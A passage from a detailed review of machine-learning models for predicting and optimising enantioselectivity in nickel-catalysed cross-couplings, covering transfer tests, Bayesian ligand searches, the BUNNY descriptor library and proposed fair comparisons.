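The model trained on D to G predicted the 17 results with a mean absolute error of 0.18 kcal/mol, a root-mean-square error of 0.24 kcal/mol and an R² of 0.59. For the best ligand, L122, it predicted a gap of 1.94 ± 0.31 kcal/mol, or about 93% e.e., which would have given a chemist good reason to try it. The measured gap was 1.68 kcal/mol, or 89% e.e.

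An error of 0.18 is small for a reaction outside the pool. It is even smaller than the model's error of 0.20 on its training data, which suggests that the results for H were fairly close together and so relatively easy to predict. A fair baseline is the error from guessing reaction H's average gap for every ligand, although that average would not be known in advance.

The published statistics set a limit on how badly that person would do. If R² is the squared correlation, as it almost certainly was in the styrene oxide tests, then even the best straight-line correction of the predictions would leave a root-mean-square error of s√(1 − R²), where s is the standard deviation of the measured gaps. The actual error can't be smaller than this, so:

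s ≤ 0.24/√(1 − 0.59) ≈ 0.37 kcal/mol

Always guessing the average gives a root-mean-square error equal to s, so the model's error of 0.24 is at most about a third lower. If the gaps follow a bell curve, guessing would give a mean absolute error of at most about 0.30, compared with the model's 0.18.

This comparison is demanding because nobody knows a reaction's average before running it, so the model had to predict the general level as well as the differences between ligands. The correlation is also unlikely to be luck, because with 17 results, the 95% range for a squared correlation of 0.59 runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. The model had clearly learned something that applies to reaction H, though the size of its advantage is uncertain.

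It is debatable how new reaction H was. It uses the same aziridine as D and E, which together supply 32 of the 46 training results, and the aziridine provides the carbon that becomes handed. The three reactions also seem to activate the aziridine in the same way. Lan and colleagues propose that in H, iodide opens the aziridine's ring to give a benzylic iodide, which then couples. Wang and colleagues propose that iodide also opens the ring in D, and Hu and colleagues found evidence that chloride or bromide does so in E. This also makes all three reactions closely related to F and G, which start from a benzylic chloride.

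The new ligand classes also share parts with ligands in the training data. The imidazoline of a PyIm ligand occurs in every BiIm ligand there, and its pyridine occurs in the one PyOx. Since the descriptors measure the space and charge around the nickel and the nitrogens, a model can compare these ligands without a category for PyIm.

The test shows that the model transfers to a closely related reaction with one new partner and rearranged ligands. It provides little evidence about reactions in which the handed carbon comes from an unfamiliar molecule, and the researchers judged the acetal partner in reaction I to be outside this model's range.

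The results for H had also been published in September 2024, ten months before *Nature* received the 2026 article, and Gallarati and colleagues describe their first two case studies as retrospective. The model did not train on reaction H, but the researchers chose it knowing that it shared a partner with their data. A prediction made before anyone had run the reaction would be stronger evidence. Tests on several outside reactions chosen by a fixed rule would also be stronger, because a single success could be a favourable case.

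### What the descriptors suggest about the mechanism

The researchers also looked at which descriptors the equations used. Each averaged model combined ten equations, and each descriptor came from one of the three modelled structures. If one step sets the handedness, descriptors from that step might be the most useful for predicting it.

The chosen descriptors differed between the two pools. For A to C, most came from radical capture and the intermediate that follows it. The most common was the bite angle at radical capture (the angle between nickel's bonds to the ligand's two nitrogens), which appeared in eight of the ten equations. For D to G, most came from one of the two transition states and fewer from the intermediate. The most common, also in eight equations, was a Sterimol B1 width at reductive elimination, measured around the bond between nickel and one of the nitrogens and counting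 only atoms within 4.5 ångströms.

Gallarati and colleagues conclude that the step that sets the product's handedness probably differs between the two groups of reactions. The pattern would fit radical capture for A to C and reductive elimination for D to G, although many of the descriptors for D to G also came from the capture step.

This is an inference from correlations. All three structures contain the same ligand and the same partners, so a ligand that is crowded in one is usually crowded in the others. The selection procedure may therefore select a descriptor from one structure merely because it is slightly less noisy there. The eight equations out of ten are also not eight independent pieces of evidence, because all ten were fitted to the same results.

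The bite angle may also be useful in the first pool partly because it separates BOX ligands from the other classes in that pool. A BOX ligand has an extra carbon, so it forms a six-membered ring with nickel, while the other four classes form a five-membered one. The larger ring tends to widen the angle. This would separate BOX from the other classes whichever step set the handedness.

Earlier papers on these reactions suggest otherwise. For reaction B, Huan and colleagues cite a computational study of a related nickel coupling in which reductive elimination sets the handedness. For reaction D, Wang and colleagues took their descriptors from the nickel(II) complex that captures the radical because they reasoned that it comes directly before the deciding step, which would make radical capture that step. These papers do not refute the inference, because neither group measured the step directly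 for its own reaction, but they show that it lacks independent support.

Wang and colleagues also compared reaction D with the styrene oxide coupling. They found that the ligand's bulk mattered more in reaction D, while its electronic effects mattered more in the styrene oxide coupling. The difference remained when they refitted the styrene oxide data with their own descriptors, so it was not just a result of using different descriptors. They still proposed similar mechanisms for both reactions, which means two couplings can depend on different features of the ligand without any known change in the deciding step.

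For each pool, a stronger statistical test would be to build a separate model from each structure and compare the errors, as the researchers did in the benchmark on the 29 ligands. This would show whether one step predicts selectivity better than the other. Calculating the competing barriers with DFT for a few ligands from each reaction would test the mechanism more directly.

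## Third case: choosing ligands for an unreported reaction

For the third case, Gallarati and colleagues chose Reaction I, which couples a benzylic acetal with an aryl iodide and had no published selectivities. One carbon atom in the acetal carries a benzene ring, a hydrogen atom and two methoxy groups (OCH₃). This carbon loses one methoxy group to become a radical, and nickel then joins it to the flat ring from the iodide. The product is an ether with a handed carbon between two rings. Arendt and Doyle had published a nickel coupling of acetals with aryl iodides in 2015, but nobody had reported a version that favoured one mirror-image form.

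### Why the linear model would not do

In reactions D to G, which supplied the linear model's training data, the radical carbon is bonded to a benzene ring, a hydrogen atom and another carbon. In reaction I, an oxygen atom replaces that other carbon. Oxygen pulls electrons towards itself through the bond but also shares some of its own with the radical, so it changes the charges and orbital energies near where the new bond forms. The researchers judged the acetal to be outside the model's domain of applicability, the range of molecules similar enough to the training data to trust its predictions.

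A linear equation still gives a prediction for a molecule outside that range. If each additional unit of a descriptor added 0.2 kcal/mol in the training data, the equation keeps adding 0.2 kcal/mol per unit, however far the new molecule is from the training molecules.

The researchers therefore switched to a Gaussian process, a model whose predictions are more uncertain for molecules less like those already measured. They also worked in rounds instead of trying to predict everything in advance. In each round, a program called EDBO+ used the model to choose a few ligands, Erin Bucci tested them, and her results were used to update the model before the next choice.

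### Predictions with an uncertainty attached

A Gaussian process starts with a rough expectation for every candidate and revises it after each measurement. The revision depends on a function called the kernel. As Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, explains, the kernel usually makes the results for two candidates more strongly correlated the closer together their descriptors are. If chemists have measured only one ligand, and measurement noise is negligible, the formulas are short:

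prediction = m + r(y − m)

uncertainty = s√(1 − r²)

Here m is the gap expected before any measurement, s is the uncertainty in that expectation, y is the measured gap, and r is the correlation between the measured ligand and the new one. Suppose m is 0.60 kcal/mol, s is 0.30, and y is 0.90. For a close relative of the measured ligand, with r = 0.8, the prediction is 0.84 ± 0.18. For a distant one, with r = 0.2, it is 0.66 ± 0.29, almost the same as before the experiment. The calculation for many measured ligands uses matrices but follows the same logic.

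Gallarati and colleagues first trained the model on about 250 published nickel couplings. As in the earlier cases, they described each reaction by the two transition states and the intermediate, so the model could compare an acetal with an aziridine or a benzylic chloride.

Researchers call this kind of start transfer learning. *ActMOF* (2026) applies it to making porous crystals called metal–organic frameworks, and keeps the old and new data separate. It takes a model of one framework, shifts and rescales its predictions to fit a few experiments on another, and models the remaining differences with a Gaussian process. This could suit a reaction like the acetal coupling, where the ranking of ligands might resemble that in older reactions while all the gaps are smaller. A single model trained on the old and new data together has to learn such a shift through the descriptors. The 250 old results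 would also outnumber the new ones by about ten to one, although the kernel gives more weight to results from similar structures.

The number of descriptors is another concern. According to Frazier, most successful applications of Bayesian optimisation have 20 dimensions or fewer, while the three structures can supply over 2,000 descriptors. The search is easy because the program only has to score a fixed list of ligands. Deciding which ligands count as similar is harder when hundreds of irrelevant descriptors contribute to the distance between them. Many descriptors are near-duplicates, so the problem is less severe than it would be with 2,000 independent ones.

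### How the program picks the next experiment

Bayesian optimisation is a loop. Garrido Torres, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Objective Active Learning Platform and Web App for Reaction Optimization*, built EDBO+ so that chemists could run this loop from a web page without programming:

1. The chemist lists the candidates, chooses descriptors for them, and decides how many experiments to run at a time.
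2. The Gaussian process predicts a result and an uncertainty for each untested candidate.
3. A formula called the acquisition function scores the candidates, and the program recommends a batch.
4. The chemist runs the batch and enters the results.
5. The program retrains the model and goes back to step 2.

The loop usually needs some initial experiments before the model can make useful predictions. Garrido Torres and colleagues found that spreading these experiments evenly over the possible conditions worked better on average than picking them at random. In reaction I, the program could start with a model already trained on the published couplings.

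The simplest acquisition function would pick the highest predicted gap, but it would tend to keep choosing close relatives of the current best ligand. Expected improvement also takes uncertainty into account. The improvement is the amount by which a new result beats the best so far, or zero if it doesn't, and the expected improvement is its average over all the results that the model considers possible. *Bayesian Optimisation* (2025) gives the formula:

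EI = (μ − b)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ

The predicted gap is μ, its uncertainty is σ, and the best gap measured so far is b. Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below z, and φ(z) is the curve's height at z.

In an invented example, the best ligand so far has a gap of 0.90 kcal/mol and two others are available:

| | Ligand P | Ligand Q |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted gap (kcal/mol) | 0.80 ± 0.30 | 0.95 ± 0.05 |
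| z | −0.33 | 1.00 |
| Chance of beating 0.90 | 37% | 84% |
| Average gain if it does (kcal/mol) | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Expected improvement (kcal/mol) | 0.076 | 0.054 |

The program would try P first, even though P's predicted gap is lower than the current best. Q will probably beat the current best, but only by a little, so a chemist who wanted any improvement at all from one last experiment would sensibly choose Q.

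Choosing a batch of ligands is harder than choosing one, because the highest-scoring ligands may be nearly identical and so succeed or fail together. Garrido Torres and colleagues therefore chose q-expected hypervolume improvement, an acquisition function designed for batches. It can handle several goals at once, such as yield and e.e. For a single goal, it reduces to the expected improvement from the best member of the batch, so adding a near-duplicate of a promising ligand raises the score little.

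### The search through 195 ligands

The researchers listed 195 ligands for reaction I. Modelling them took two weeks, but testing them all would have taken much longer, because only about 47% are commercially available. A chemist would have to make the other hundred or so, often in several steps.

To keep the search manageable, the researchers varied only the ligand and held the solvent, reducing agent and temperature fixed. The 2022 work, which optimised yield as well as selectivity for the styrene oxide coupling, used EDBO+ to search 16 ligands under 108 combinations of other conditions, or 1,728 possibilities. With 195 ligands, the same conditions would give 21,060 possibilities.

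The program recommended four to six ligands per round. It explored BOX ligands in round 2 and concentrated on PyOx ligands in rounds 3 and 4, where it found the best results:

| Ligand | Class | Measured e.e. | Energy gap at 25 °C (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L116 | PyOx | 68% | 0.98 |
| L79 | PyOx | 66% | 0.94 |
| L91 | PyOx | 65% | 0.92 |

Gallarati and colleagues count 26 experiments in four rounds, but four rounds of at most six experiments could total only 24. Their map of the tested ligands also includes a round 0, a fifth batch that would account for the difference.

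The best result, 68% e.e., is an 84:16 mixture of the two enantiomers. The researchers call this selectivity modest, and a chemist who needed one enantiomer would usually want much better. The three leading ligands are so close in selectivity that their order may not mean much.

In the published reactions used for training, the best ligands were BiIm, BiOx, PyIm or BOX, not the winning class, PyOx. A chemist who copied the ligand from the nearest published reaction would probably have started with the wrong class, as in the move from reaction F to reaction G. The program moved away from these classes once it had new results. The literature data may not have pointed towards PyOx at first, and the choice may have depended mostly on the new experiments.

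### What SHAP adds about the three structures

A Gaussian process has no short equation with a weight for each descriptor, so the researchers used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) to see which descriptors influenced its predictions. SHAP takes the difference between a prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the descriptors, using a rule from game theory for sharing a payout fairly among players who earned it together.

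Suppose the average prediction is 0.50 kcal/mol and the prediction for a certain ligand is 0.90. The prediction would be 0.70 using only the ligand's crowding and 0.60 using only its charge. If crowding is added first, it contributes 0.20 and charge contributes the other 0.20. If charge is added first, it contributes 0.10 and crowding contributes 0.30. SHAP averages the two orders, assigning 0.25 to crowding and 0.15 to charge, which add up to the 0.40 difference from the average prediction.

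For the model of reaction I, the most influential descriptors were buried volumes and atomic charges. Of the most important descriptors, 36% came from the reductive elimination transition state, 34% from the nickel(III) intermediate and 30% from the radical capture transition state. This split is nearly even, so it doesn't suggest that any one step sets the handedness. Six of the top ten descriptors came from reductive elimination and only one from radical capture, but ten is a small sample.

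The even split gives only mild support to the decision to model all three structures. Crowding in one structure usually goes with crowding in the others, so SHAP may split importance among descriptors that carry much the same information. SHAP also explains the model's predictions rather than the reaction itself, and since roughly nine-tenths of the training results came from other couplings, its ranking may reflect those couplings more than reaction I.

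### Was L116 really the best ligand?

Gallarati and colleagues write that the program identified the "likely optimal" ligands in the search space. The other 169 ligands were never tested, so this conclusion depends on the model. The model's mean absolute error at round 4 was 0.33 kcal/mol, which the researchers considered acceptable. It was slightly lower, 0.29, in the new experiments on reactions D and G. If the model predicts 0.98 kcal/mol for a ligand, an error of 0.33 would put the real e.e. at about 50% or 80%.

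They stopped when the average expected improvement for round 5 dropped to about 5%. The article doesn't define the percentage, but if it is relative to the best gap so far, 5% is about 0.05 kcal/mol and would raise the e.e. from 68% to 70%. In the 2022 work, Garrido Torres and colleagues cited an average of about 1% as a sign that further experiments would bring little improvement.

A ligand with a low expected improvement can still have a fair chance of beating the best one found so far. If the errors follow a bell curve, a mean absolute error of 0.33 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.41. An untested ligand with a predicted gap of 0.60 would then have an expected improvement of only 0.04 kcal/mol over L116, but an 18% chance of beating it. Ten such ligands would include nearly two better ones on average, and a typical better one would reach about 77% e.e. The model's own uncertainties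 may have been smaller, which would make the chances look worse. Still, an average of 5% is weak evidence that the best of the 195 ligands had already been found.

The fixed conditions are probably a bigger limitation. Switching to manganese in reaction E reduced the energy gap by about 1.2 kcal/mol, which is more than L116's entire gap of 0.98 kcal/mol. Different conditions might improve reaction I or make another ligand the best choice. Cooling alone would probably not be enough, because if L116's gap stayed the same, going from 25 °C to −20 °C would raise the e.e. only from 68% to 75%. Reaching 90% at 25 °C would require a gap of 1.74 kcal/mol.

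### The missing baselines

This is the study's only prospective search, and in that respect it is stronger evidence than reaction H. But the researchers already had some familiarity with the reaction. In the acknowledgements, they thank M. A. Borden for work on asymmetric nickel couplings of benzylic acetals, though they don't say whether that work influenced the list of ligands or the conditions.

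More importantly, the article compares the campaign neither with a random choice of ligands nor with a start without literature data. A random choice is a stronger competitor than it sounds. If a chemist picked 26 of the 195 ligands blindly, the chance of including at least one really good one would be:

| Ligands that count as good | Chance that 26 random picks include one |
|---|---|
| The single best | 13% |
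| The top 5 | 51% |
| The top 10 | 77% |
| The top 20 | 95% |

Nobody knows where L116 ranks among the 195 ligands. If a dozen of them would give about 68% e.e., random testing would probably have found one too. If L116 is the best, random testing would have found it only about one time in eight. A chemist who tried two ligands from each of the five classes and then pursued the most promising class might also have reached PyOx in a similar number of experiments.

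There is good evidence from other reactions that Bayesian optimisation beats random choice. Garrido Torres and colleagues replayed 352 palladium couplings with known results, running five campaigns of 30 experiments from different starting points. EDBO+ was more likely than random sampling to find conditions with high conversion and selectivity. *The Catechol Benchmark* (2025) ran a similar test on other reaction data from 30 random starts. The optimisers usually found the best conditions within about 20 steps and beat random search by a wide margin.

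Those tests involved conditions such as solvent, base, temperature or reaction time, so they can't show how well the method works when the only choice is among 195 ligands. In the palladium replay, quantum-chemical descriptors did only slightly better than one-hot encoding, which labels each ingredient without describing it. Labels can't help with reaction I, where each ligand appears only once, but descriptors of the free ligand, which take less computation, might have worked as well as those based on transition states. The campaign did not compare the two.

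The value of the literature data is equally uncertain. In a test on simulated reactions, *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) found that an optimiser starting from scratch reached nearly the best yield, but slowly. A method that combined a language model's chemical knowledge with a Gaussian process needed substantially fewer experiments. This makes it plausible that prior knowledge helps, but that knowledge came from a language model rather than 250 measured couplings. Prior data can also mislead when the new reaction works best with a different ligand class, as reaction I did.

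Without these comparisons, it is unclear how much the transition-state descriptors, the published data and the program's choices each contributed to the 68% result. All three may have helped, or one may account for nearly all of it.

The researchers could test this on reactions that have already been run. Reaction A has published results for 25 ligands. They could hide those results, train the model on the other couplings, and reveal the hidden values a few at a time for the ligands EDBO+ selects. Repeating the search once with randomly chosen ligands, once without literature data and once with simpler descriptors would show how many experiments each part of the method saves.

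## A simpler ligand library from the same laboratories

The Utah–UCLA pipeline builds new structures for every pair of coupling partners. A simpler approach is to describe each ligand once, without partners, and use the same numbers for every reaction. Doyle and Sigman have also tried this, with Sarah Reisman's group at the California Institute of Technology. *BUNNY* (Gutiérrez-Valencia, Schleinitz and colleagues, 2026) presents a public library of ligand descriptors and uses it to model four nickel couplings, one of them new. It came out a few months after the Utah–UCLA study, in which Gallarati and colleagues thank four of the *BUNNY* authors for curating a ligand library that inspired their work.

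### Descriptors without coupling partners

BUNNY covers 1,106 ligands that hold a metal through two nitrogen atoms. About 300 came from the three groups' own reactions and a limited search of the literature. The researchers then added others that chemists can buy or could probably make. The library includes the five ligand classes from the Utah–UCLA study and two classes without handedness, the bipyridines and phenanthrolines.

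The researchers used DFT to describe three structures for each ligand: the ligand alone, the ligand on a nickel atom with two hydrogens, and the ligand on a nickel atom with two fluorines. The hydrogen complex is flat, with nickel at the centre of a square, while the fluorine complex is tetrahedral. Nickel(II) can take either shape, depending on its surroundings, so the library includes both. Each complex has 128 descriptors and the bare ligand has 83.

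DFT calculations on more than a thousand ligands take a lot of computing, but a chemist studying a new coupling reaction can download the descriptors and start modelling right away, without repeating the calculations.

A ligand has the same descriptors in every reaction, so a linear model ranks the ligands in the same order for every partner, as the older equations did. Such a model should transfer well between reactions that favour the same ligands, but it can't predict that a new partner will favour different ones.

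To collect data, the researchers chose 31 ligands spread across the library's range of descriptors. The set covers all seven classes, and 23 of the ligands are one-handed. The researchers tested the set in four couplings:

| | With an aryl iodide | With an acyl chloride |
|---|---|---|
| **Benzylic chloride** | known reaction, BiOx best | known reaction, BOX best |
| **Aziridine** | known reaction, BiOx best | new reaction, BOX best |

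Because every coupling used the same ligands, this table has far fewer gaps than the published data that Gallarati and colleagues had to use.

### Aryl iodides: one angle and two short equations

The two couplings with an aryl iodide gave quite different yields, but the same rule worked for both. It uses the angle formed by a nitrogen, the carbon next to it, and the matching carbon in the other half of the ligand. Every ligand with an angle below 100° gave a yield under 30%. Ligands above 100° gave yields ranging from low to high, so the rule is useful only for excluding ligands.

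A small angle mostly indicates that the ligand forms a six-membered ring with nickel, as BOX ligands do, which a chemist could see in a drawing. The rule would have given chemists reason to avoid the four BOX ligands that failed in reaction D, but it applies only to couplings like these. BOX ligands are the best class for acyl chlorides, for which the researchers found no accurate yield rule.

After removing the ligands that failed the rule, they trained two equations on selectivities from the aziridine coupling and averaged the predictions:

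ΔΔG‡ = 0.44 + 0.43(shielding) + 0.24(buried volume)

ΔΔG‡ = 0.44 + 0.52(surface area) − 0.55(B5 width)

The shielding term describes the electrons around one carbon and mainly separates PyOx ligands, which were usually less selective, from the rest. The other terms describe bulk. A larger complex is generally more selective, but a group that sticks out far from one of the nickel–nitrogen bonds reduces selectivity.

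The averaged model predicted the benzylic chloride coupling with a mean absolute error of 0.26 kcal/mol. It underestimated several ligands but ranked the ligands well overall, with a squared correlation of 0.92. A chemist could probably correct much of the error by testing a few ligands in the new reaction and rescaling the predictions.

This result is weak evidence that the descriptors are needed, because the researchers had already tested the same ligands in the aziridine coupling. The selectivities in the two reactions correlate strongly, so a chemist could have skipped the descriptors and assumed that the best ligands for one would be the best for the other.

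Predicting new ligands requires descriptors. To test such predictions, the researchers trained equations on both reactions and chose five ligands from outside the set of 31. The angle rule excluded two, and the equations predicted the other three with an error of 0.14 kcal/mol. That is very accurate, but three ligands are a small sample.

### Acyl chlorides: a new reaction and a harder modelling problem

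An acyl chloride contributes a carbon double-bonded to oxygen, so the product is a ketone. Reisman's group had already coupled acyl chlorides with benzylic chlorides. Coupling them with aziridines was new and gives β-amino ketones, which resemble parts of many drugs.

The same three BOX ligands were the most selective in both reactions, giving 82–83% e.e. with the aziridine and 85–91% with the benzylic chloride. In the aziridine reaction, however, the ligand that gave 83% e.e. produced only a 15% yield.

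The researchers therefore kept these three ligands and used EDBO+ to search for better conditions. After four rounds, the yield had reached 31%, but the e.e. had dropped to 43%. Those rounds did show that zinc was the best reducing agent and that acetonitrile was a promising solvent. The researchers then added solvent mixtures, temperature and the amount and type of acid to the search, and reached a 56% yield with 78% e.e. The whole campaign took 31 screening reactions and 41 optimisation reactions.

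The library's descriptors contributed less to this success than the choice of test set did. They helped the researchers choose a varied set of ligands, but the researchers found the best three by testing the whole set. EDBO+ then treated the ligands as labels, without using their descriptors. The acetal search in the Utah–UCLA study instead varied the ligand while keeping the conditions fixed, and reached at most 68% e.e. The two reactions are too different for a fair comparison, but a chemist could sensibly combine the strategies.

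Modelling the acyl couplings was harder. The researchers had little success with linear equations. The best single descriptor was an orbital energy for BiOx ligands but a measure of bulk for BOX and PyOx ligands. They switched to kernel ridge regression, which can fit curves because it bases each prediction on how similar a ligand is to the ones already measured. Their best model used only two descriptors, the hardness of the fluorine complex and a Sterimol width.

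| Test on ligands absent from the training data | Mean absolute error (kcal/mol) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Aryl couplings, three ligands left after the angle rule | 0.14 | – |
| Acyl couplings, all five ligands | 0.30 | −0.27 |
| Acyl couplings, without tert-butyl BOX | 0.16 | 0.81 |

A negative R² means that guessing the average measured value every time would have given smaller squared errors. One ligand, a BOX with two bulky tert-butyl groups, caused most of the problem. The model predicted about 50% e.e. for it, but it gave essentially none in either reaction. Gutiérrez-Valencia and colleagues think the ligand is too bulky to bind nickel properly. The model had learned that bulkier ligands are more selective, so it would overrate a ligand with this problem.

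The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers excluded this ligand after seeing the result. A chemist using the model would have had no warning from it. The angle rule had also removed this ligand, along with one other, from the aryl test. Without this ligand, the errors for the two types of coupling are almost the same, so the gap between 0.14 and 0.30 is weak evidence about which type is easier to model.

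### Which step sets the handedness

The aryl models used only descriptors of the flat hydrogen complex, while the acyl model used only descriptors of the tetrahedral fluorine complex. To see whether this reflected a real difference in mechanism, the researchers used DFT to compute the reaction paths for one BiOx and one BOX ligand, with the benzylic chloride as the partner.

These two ligands favour the same mirror-image product with the aryl iodide (71% and 79% e.e.) but opposite products with the acyl chloride.

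The calculations ruled out two simple explanations. The flat form of the nickel(II) intermediate was more stable in all four cases, so its shape does not change with the partner. It is also unlikely that radical capture and reductive elimination merge into one step in the acyl coupling, as Spielvogel and colleagues had proposed for another type of nickel catalyst. The remaining explanation was that a different step sets the handedness:

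| Coupling | Ligand | Handedness-setting step | Computed gap (kcal/mol) | Measured e.e. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aryl iodide | BiOx | radical capture | 1.4 | 71% |
| Aryl iodide | BOX | reductive elimination | 1.1 | 79% |
| Acyl chloride | BiOx | reductive elimination | – | 38%, opposite product |
| Acyl chloride | BOX | reductive elimination | – | 90% |

In the aryl coupling, the nickel(III) intermediate formed by capturing the radical lies 2.3 to 4.4 kcal/mol above nickel(II) in energy. In the acyl coupling, it lies about 2 kcal/mol below nickel(II), so the catalyst tends to remain as nickel(III), and reductive elimination becomes the difficult step for both ligands.

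For the BOX ligand in the aryl coupling, the transition state for reductive elimination lies 3.1 kcal/mol above the one for capture. At 25 °C, nickel therefore releases the radical about 190 times for every time it forms the product, so which face of the radical it captured first hardly matters.

For the BiOx ligand, the two transition states differ by only 0.1 kcal/mol. If that figure were exact, about 54% of captured radicals would go on to form the product and the rest would escape, so both steps would influence the outcome. With an error of up to 1 kcal/mol in either direction, which is normal for DFT, the share forming product could be anywhere from about 18% to 86%. The computed gaps of 1.4 and 1.1 kcal/mol, which correspond to about 83% and 73% e.e., also put the two ligands in the wrong order.

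The measured selectivities offer some support. According to the calculations, changing the partner changes the deciding step for the BiOx ligand but not for the BOX ligand. The BiOx ligand's selectivity also changed more, from 71% e.e. to 38% e.e., and the two ligands stopped favouring the same product. This fits well, but the pattern is based on only two ligands.

The calculations do not explain why linear models failed for the acyl couplings. The researchers had suspected that the step varied between ligand classes there, but in the DFT calculations it was the same for both ligands. The step did differ in the aryl coupling, where linear models worked. They probably worked because the angle rule had already removed the BOX ligands from the aryl data, leaving a more uniform group. Refitting the aryl data with the BOX ligands included would test this.

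### What the calculations mean for the Utah–UCLA inference

Gallarati and colleagues inferred from their selected descriptors that the handedness-setting step probably differs between reactions A–C and D–G. BUNNY supports the general idea that this step can differ between reactions, using computed barriers. It also suggests that the step can change between ligands within one reaction, which is a good reason to describe both steps.

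The specific pattern of radical capture in A–C and reductive elimination in D–G has much less support. Reaction B joins a benzylic radical to an acyl group, and BUNNY's calculations for that kind of coupling favour reductive elimination. Reaction F uses only BiOx ligands and resembles BUNNY's coupling of a benzylic chloride with an aryl iodide, where capture narrowly decides the outcome for the BiOx ligand.

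Reaction F and reaction G, which uses BOX ligands, support the same conclusion. Reisman's group had studied couplings of G's type in *Mechanistic Investigation of Ni-Catalyzed Reductive Cross-Coupling of Alkenyl and Benzyl Electrophiles* (2023) and suggested that radical capture sets the handedness with one BOX ligand. BUNNY found that reductive elimination sets it for a different BOX ligand with an aryl iodide, so the ligand class alone does not determine which step matters.

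Calculations on BiIm ligands also disagree. One group found that radical capture matched its measured selectivity, but its calculations started from a flat nickel(II) complex. Lau and colleagues had calculated that the tetrahedral form was more stable for a similar ligand, and their results pointed to reductive elimination. These studies used different reaction partners, so they may all be right about their own reactions. For now, chemists can use the most frequently selected descriptors as a hint about where to run calculations, but not as evidence of the mechanism.

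### Are transition-state descriptors worth the cost?

BUNNY's results suggest that chemists could choose a ligand without a model by starting with the best one from a coupling that uses the same type of flat-carbon partner. Gutiérrez-Valencia and colleagues point out that the same BOX ligand is the best reported for coupling alkenyl bromides with both benzylic chlorides and aziridines. Reaction G also uses an alkenyl bromide, so a chemist following this rule would have looked at reaction E and chosen a BOX ligand instead of L3, the BiOx ligand that did well in reaction F but poorly in reaction G.

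The rule has exceptions. The best ligands for the acetal in reaction I were PyOx, although its flat-carbon partner was an aryl iodide. A BUNNY model trained on the other aryl couplings would probably have done no better, because it had learned that PyOx ligands are usually less selective. The rule also doesn't help with flat-carbon partners that nobody has studied, and it can't predict how much selectivity will drop, whereas the transition-state model did so for L3.

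Sigman also co-wrote a study that strengthens the case for simple descriptors. In *Cost-Effective Quantum-Mechanical Workflows for Molecular Machine Learning*, Dalmau, Jacot-Descombes and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published DFT-based models with descriptors from xTB and related fast methods. One of the datasets was the 29-ligand styrene oxide set that Gallarati and colleagues used as their benchmark. On that set, a model with two of the faster descriptors, both of a nickel complex, did about as well as the best equation from 2021, which used three DFT descriptors. Both models scored 7 out of 10 on a scale that combines accuracy with checks for overfitting. Calculating the faster descriptors took 8 to 73 minutes per dataset on eight processors.

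That comparison did not include the transition-state model, whose advantage over the 2021 equation on this dataset is uncertain. A small set of descriptors also makes a chance correlation less likely. The 39 types that Dalmau and colleagues used form about 9,000 sets of three, compared with 72 million for the 756 descriptors of a single structure in the Utah–UCLA pipeline. Measuring some of the 39 at several atoms raises the number of sets, but it stays far below 72 million.

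They also found that, for a group of palladium complexes, the energy gap between the key orbitals calculated with GFN2-xTB had almost no correlation with the DFT value (R² = 0.06). Another fast method, PTB, did much better. The Utah–UCLA transition-state pipeline takes its electronic descriptors from a variant of GFN2-xTB, so it would be worth checking them against DFT for a sample of the nickel structures to see whether another method might improve the pipeline.

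Computing time is a weak argument against using transition states, because making the ligands takes much longer. The greater obstacle is the expertise needed to build templates for a new mechanism. The effort would still be worthwhile if transition states gave a modest but reliable gain in accuracy.

### A test that could settle it

The published errors can't settle this because the tests are too different to compare. BUNNY's error was 0.14 kcal/mol for new ligands, against 0.29 for new combinations in reactions D and G in the Utah–UCLA study. But BUNNY's figure comes from three ligands in reactions that were already in the training data. The BUNNY researchers had also run those reactions themselves under consistent conditions, whereas Gallarati and colleagues trained on results from several groups and changed the reducing agent in one of their tests.

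The ranges of selectivity differ too. The five ligands in BUNNY's test had predicted values between 1% and 58% e.e., or energy gaps of roughly 0 to 0.8 kcal/mol. Gallarati and colleagues highlight individual results for D and G from 59% to 90% e.e., or about 0.8 to 1.7 kcal/mol. The two studies also used different rules to exclude low-yielding ligands. BUNNY's acyl data include gaps with opposite signs because some ligands favour the opposite product.

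A fair test would change only the descriptors and keep the same reactions, training and test split, and type of model. BUNNY's four couplings are well suited to this. The 23 one-handed ligands and four pairs of partners give 92 combinations, most of them already measured, and the best ligand class is known to change from BiOx to BOX when an acyl chloride replaces the aryl iodide.

Researchers could train one model on BUNNY's descriptors and another on transition-state descriptors, using all the aryl results and only a few acyl ones, then test both on the remaining acyl results. They should also include two baselines that need little computation, one using simple xTB descriptors and one using just a label for each ligand class. If only the transition-state model predicted the switch to BOX, that would be strong evidence that its descriptors are worth the extra work. If the simpler models did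 equally well, most chemists could use the library instead.

The test would need hardly any new experiments. It would need templates for the acyl couplings and then calculations for 92 combinations, which would take about a week at the pace of the acetal search.

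## Deep learning from larger collections of reactions

BUNNY and the Utah–UCLA pipeline both describe molecules with numerical features that chemists chose, because a model can't reliably learn which features matter from only a few dozen results. In the University of Utah press release, Sigman said that large, high-quality experimental datasets are very expensive and slow to collect in chemistry. For a few popular reactions, however, decades of papers contain thousands of results. That is enough to train a deep neural network, a model with many layers of adjustable weights that can learn useful features directly from molecular structures.

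### ChemAHNet

ChemAHNet is a network of this kind for asymmetric hydrogenation, the type of reaction Knowles used to make L-dopa. Bo Zhang's group at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen developed it with colleagues in Macau and Guangzhou and announced it in December 2025. It predicts how selective a reaction will be and which mirror-image form will dominate.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined ChemAHNet and its data in *RxnPFN*. The reactions come from a database of 12,619 hydrogenations published between 2000 and 2020. ChemAHNet uses 9,478 of them, including 940 for testing, whereas the styrene oxide model had 52 reactions in all.

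Cheng (2025), in *Chemistry-informed AI predicts outcomes of complex asymmetric hydrogenation*, an account by one of the developers, describes three modules:

1. The moiety identification module picks out fragments of different sizes in each molecule.
2. The reaction components integration module combines the fragments from all the ingredients into one representation of the reaction.
3. The molecular interaction module learns how the ingredients act together, and predicts how the starting material meets the metal.

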